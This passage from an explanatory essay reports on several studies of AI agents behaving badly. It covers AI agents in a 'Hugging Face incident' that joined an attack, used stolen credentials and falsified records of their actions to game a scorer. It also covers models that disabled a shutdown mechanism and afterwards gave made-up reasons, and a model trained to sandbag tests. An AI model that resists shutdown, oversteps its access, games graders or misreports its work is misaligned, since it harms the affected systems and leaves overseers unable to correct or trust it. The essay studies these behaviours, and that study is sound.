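| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Each agent was also assigned a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. So the investigation changed the emphasis of the original explanation more than it replaced it. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

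METR acknowledges how far it had to trust its AI assistants, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The assistants made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR couldn't rule out that the assistants had misled it on purpose. At least 96 transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

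Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, also puts learning about the scorer first in his summary of the investigation, but he worked on the same data, so this isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the assessment informed its analysis, so any agreement there would also carry limited weight. METR's conclusion is probably the best available account of why most of the agents joined, but the percentages are rough.

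### Testing a model's stated reasons

METR could at least read what the agents wrote while working. Schlatter and colleagues couldn't do this with o3, because OpenAI doesn't release that model's reasoning, so they asked the models to explain themselves afterwards. Many answered that they had disabled the shutdown to finish the task. Other answers were false. One model claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite.

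Models also often gave a more plausible excuse, that they had ignored the user's instruction to allow shutdown because the developer's instructions ranked higher. If that had been the reason, they should have complied more often when the researchers moved the instruction into the developer's message, but they complied less often. Schlatter and colleagues think it likely that the models made up the reason after the fact.

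The same kind of test gave more support to Gemini's stated reason, which was that it needed to finish its task. It stopped resisting when the researchers told it that shutdown mattered more, or when they waited until the task was done. But Google DeepMind found that in a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The proportion was 89 percent in the smaller number of these runs in which it had received a warning beforehand. Gemini may have wanted to finish the maths and also thought that it was solving a puzzle about shutdown.

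METR couldn't run a test like this on the Hugging Face agents because it had no access to the model behind most of them. One could instead tell similar agents, truthfully, that nobody will check how they got their answers. If METR is right about their main motive, most of them should then submit the answers they have and lose interest in the scorer. For now, the best sign that the agents' reasoning was sincere is that they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in doctoring their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't see it.

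### From a motive to a goal

The formal models assume that an agent has a fixed goal that ranks every state. Knowing why an agent did something falls well short of knowing such a goal. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model, but they didn't all make the same choices. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for several hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. But METR describes one agent that refused because the activity was malicious, and another that continued to use stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. These differences make it hard to infer a single goal from the model's behaviour, though they don't prove that the agents' goals differed, because the agents had different exercises and had read different messages.

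Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. An observer who was certain that each agent wanted only to pass its own test would have mispredicted this. Perhaps the agents wanted to help each other for its own sake, or were repeating a habit. One researcher told METR that the agents had received some training in collaboration. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, although The Decoder reports that METR considers this one of the central questions to ask after such incidents.

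The results of the shutdown tests are also consistent with several goals, some of which a commenter on Palisade's post listed. The models might want to do as they are told, or they might have a strong drive to complete the kind of task they met in training. They might also behave as if a hidden examiner were going to grade them, whether or not they believe there is one. These goals would usually lead to the same actions in ordinary use. To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which the goals would lead to different actions, just as a door from the start to A distinguishes an AI that wants A from one that values the hub for itself.

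A hidden behaviour in the auditing games needn't involve a goal. Cedar's trainers taught it directly to do badly on tests, so the auditors who caught it had found a habit, and they needed no evidence that it was choosing means to an end. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasoned about when to sandbag might be easier to catch, because it could give itself away, or harder, because it could adapt.

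None of these studies measured expected power. The 66 agents that showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials come closest to the theory, since both would be useful for many different goals. But METR counted these agents without estimating how much better an agent could do with infrastructure or credentials. No one observed the formal ranking reversal between a developer and an outsider, either. The auditors changed their minds about whether Cedar was hiding an ability, but they never ranked the positions it could reach.
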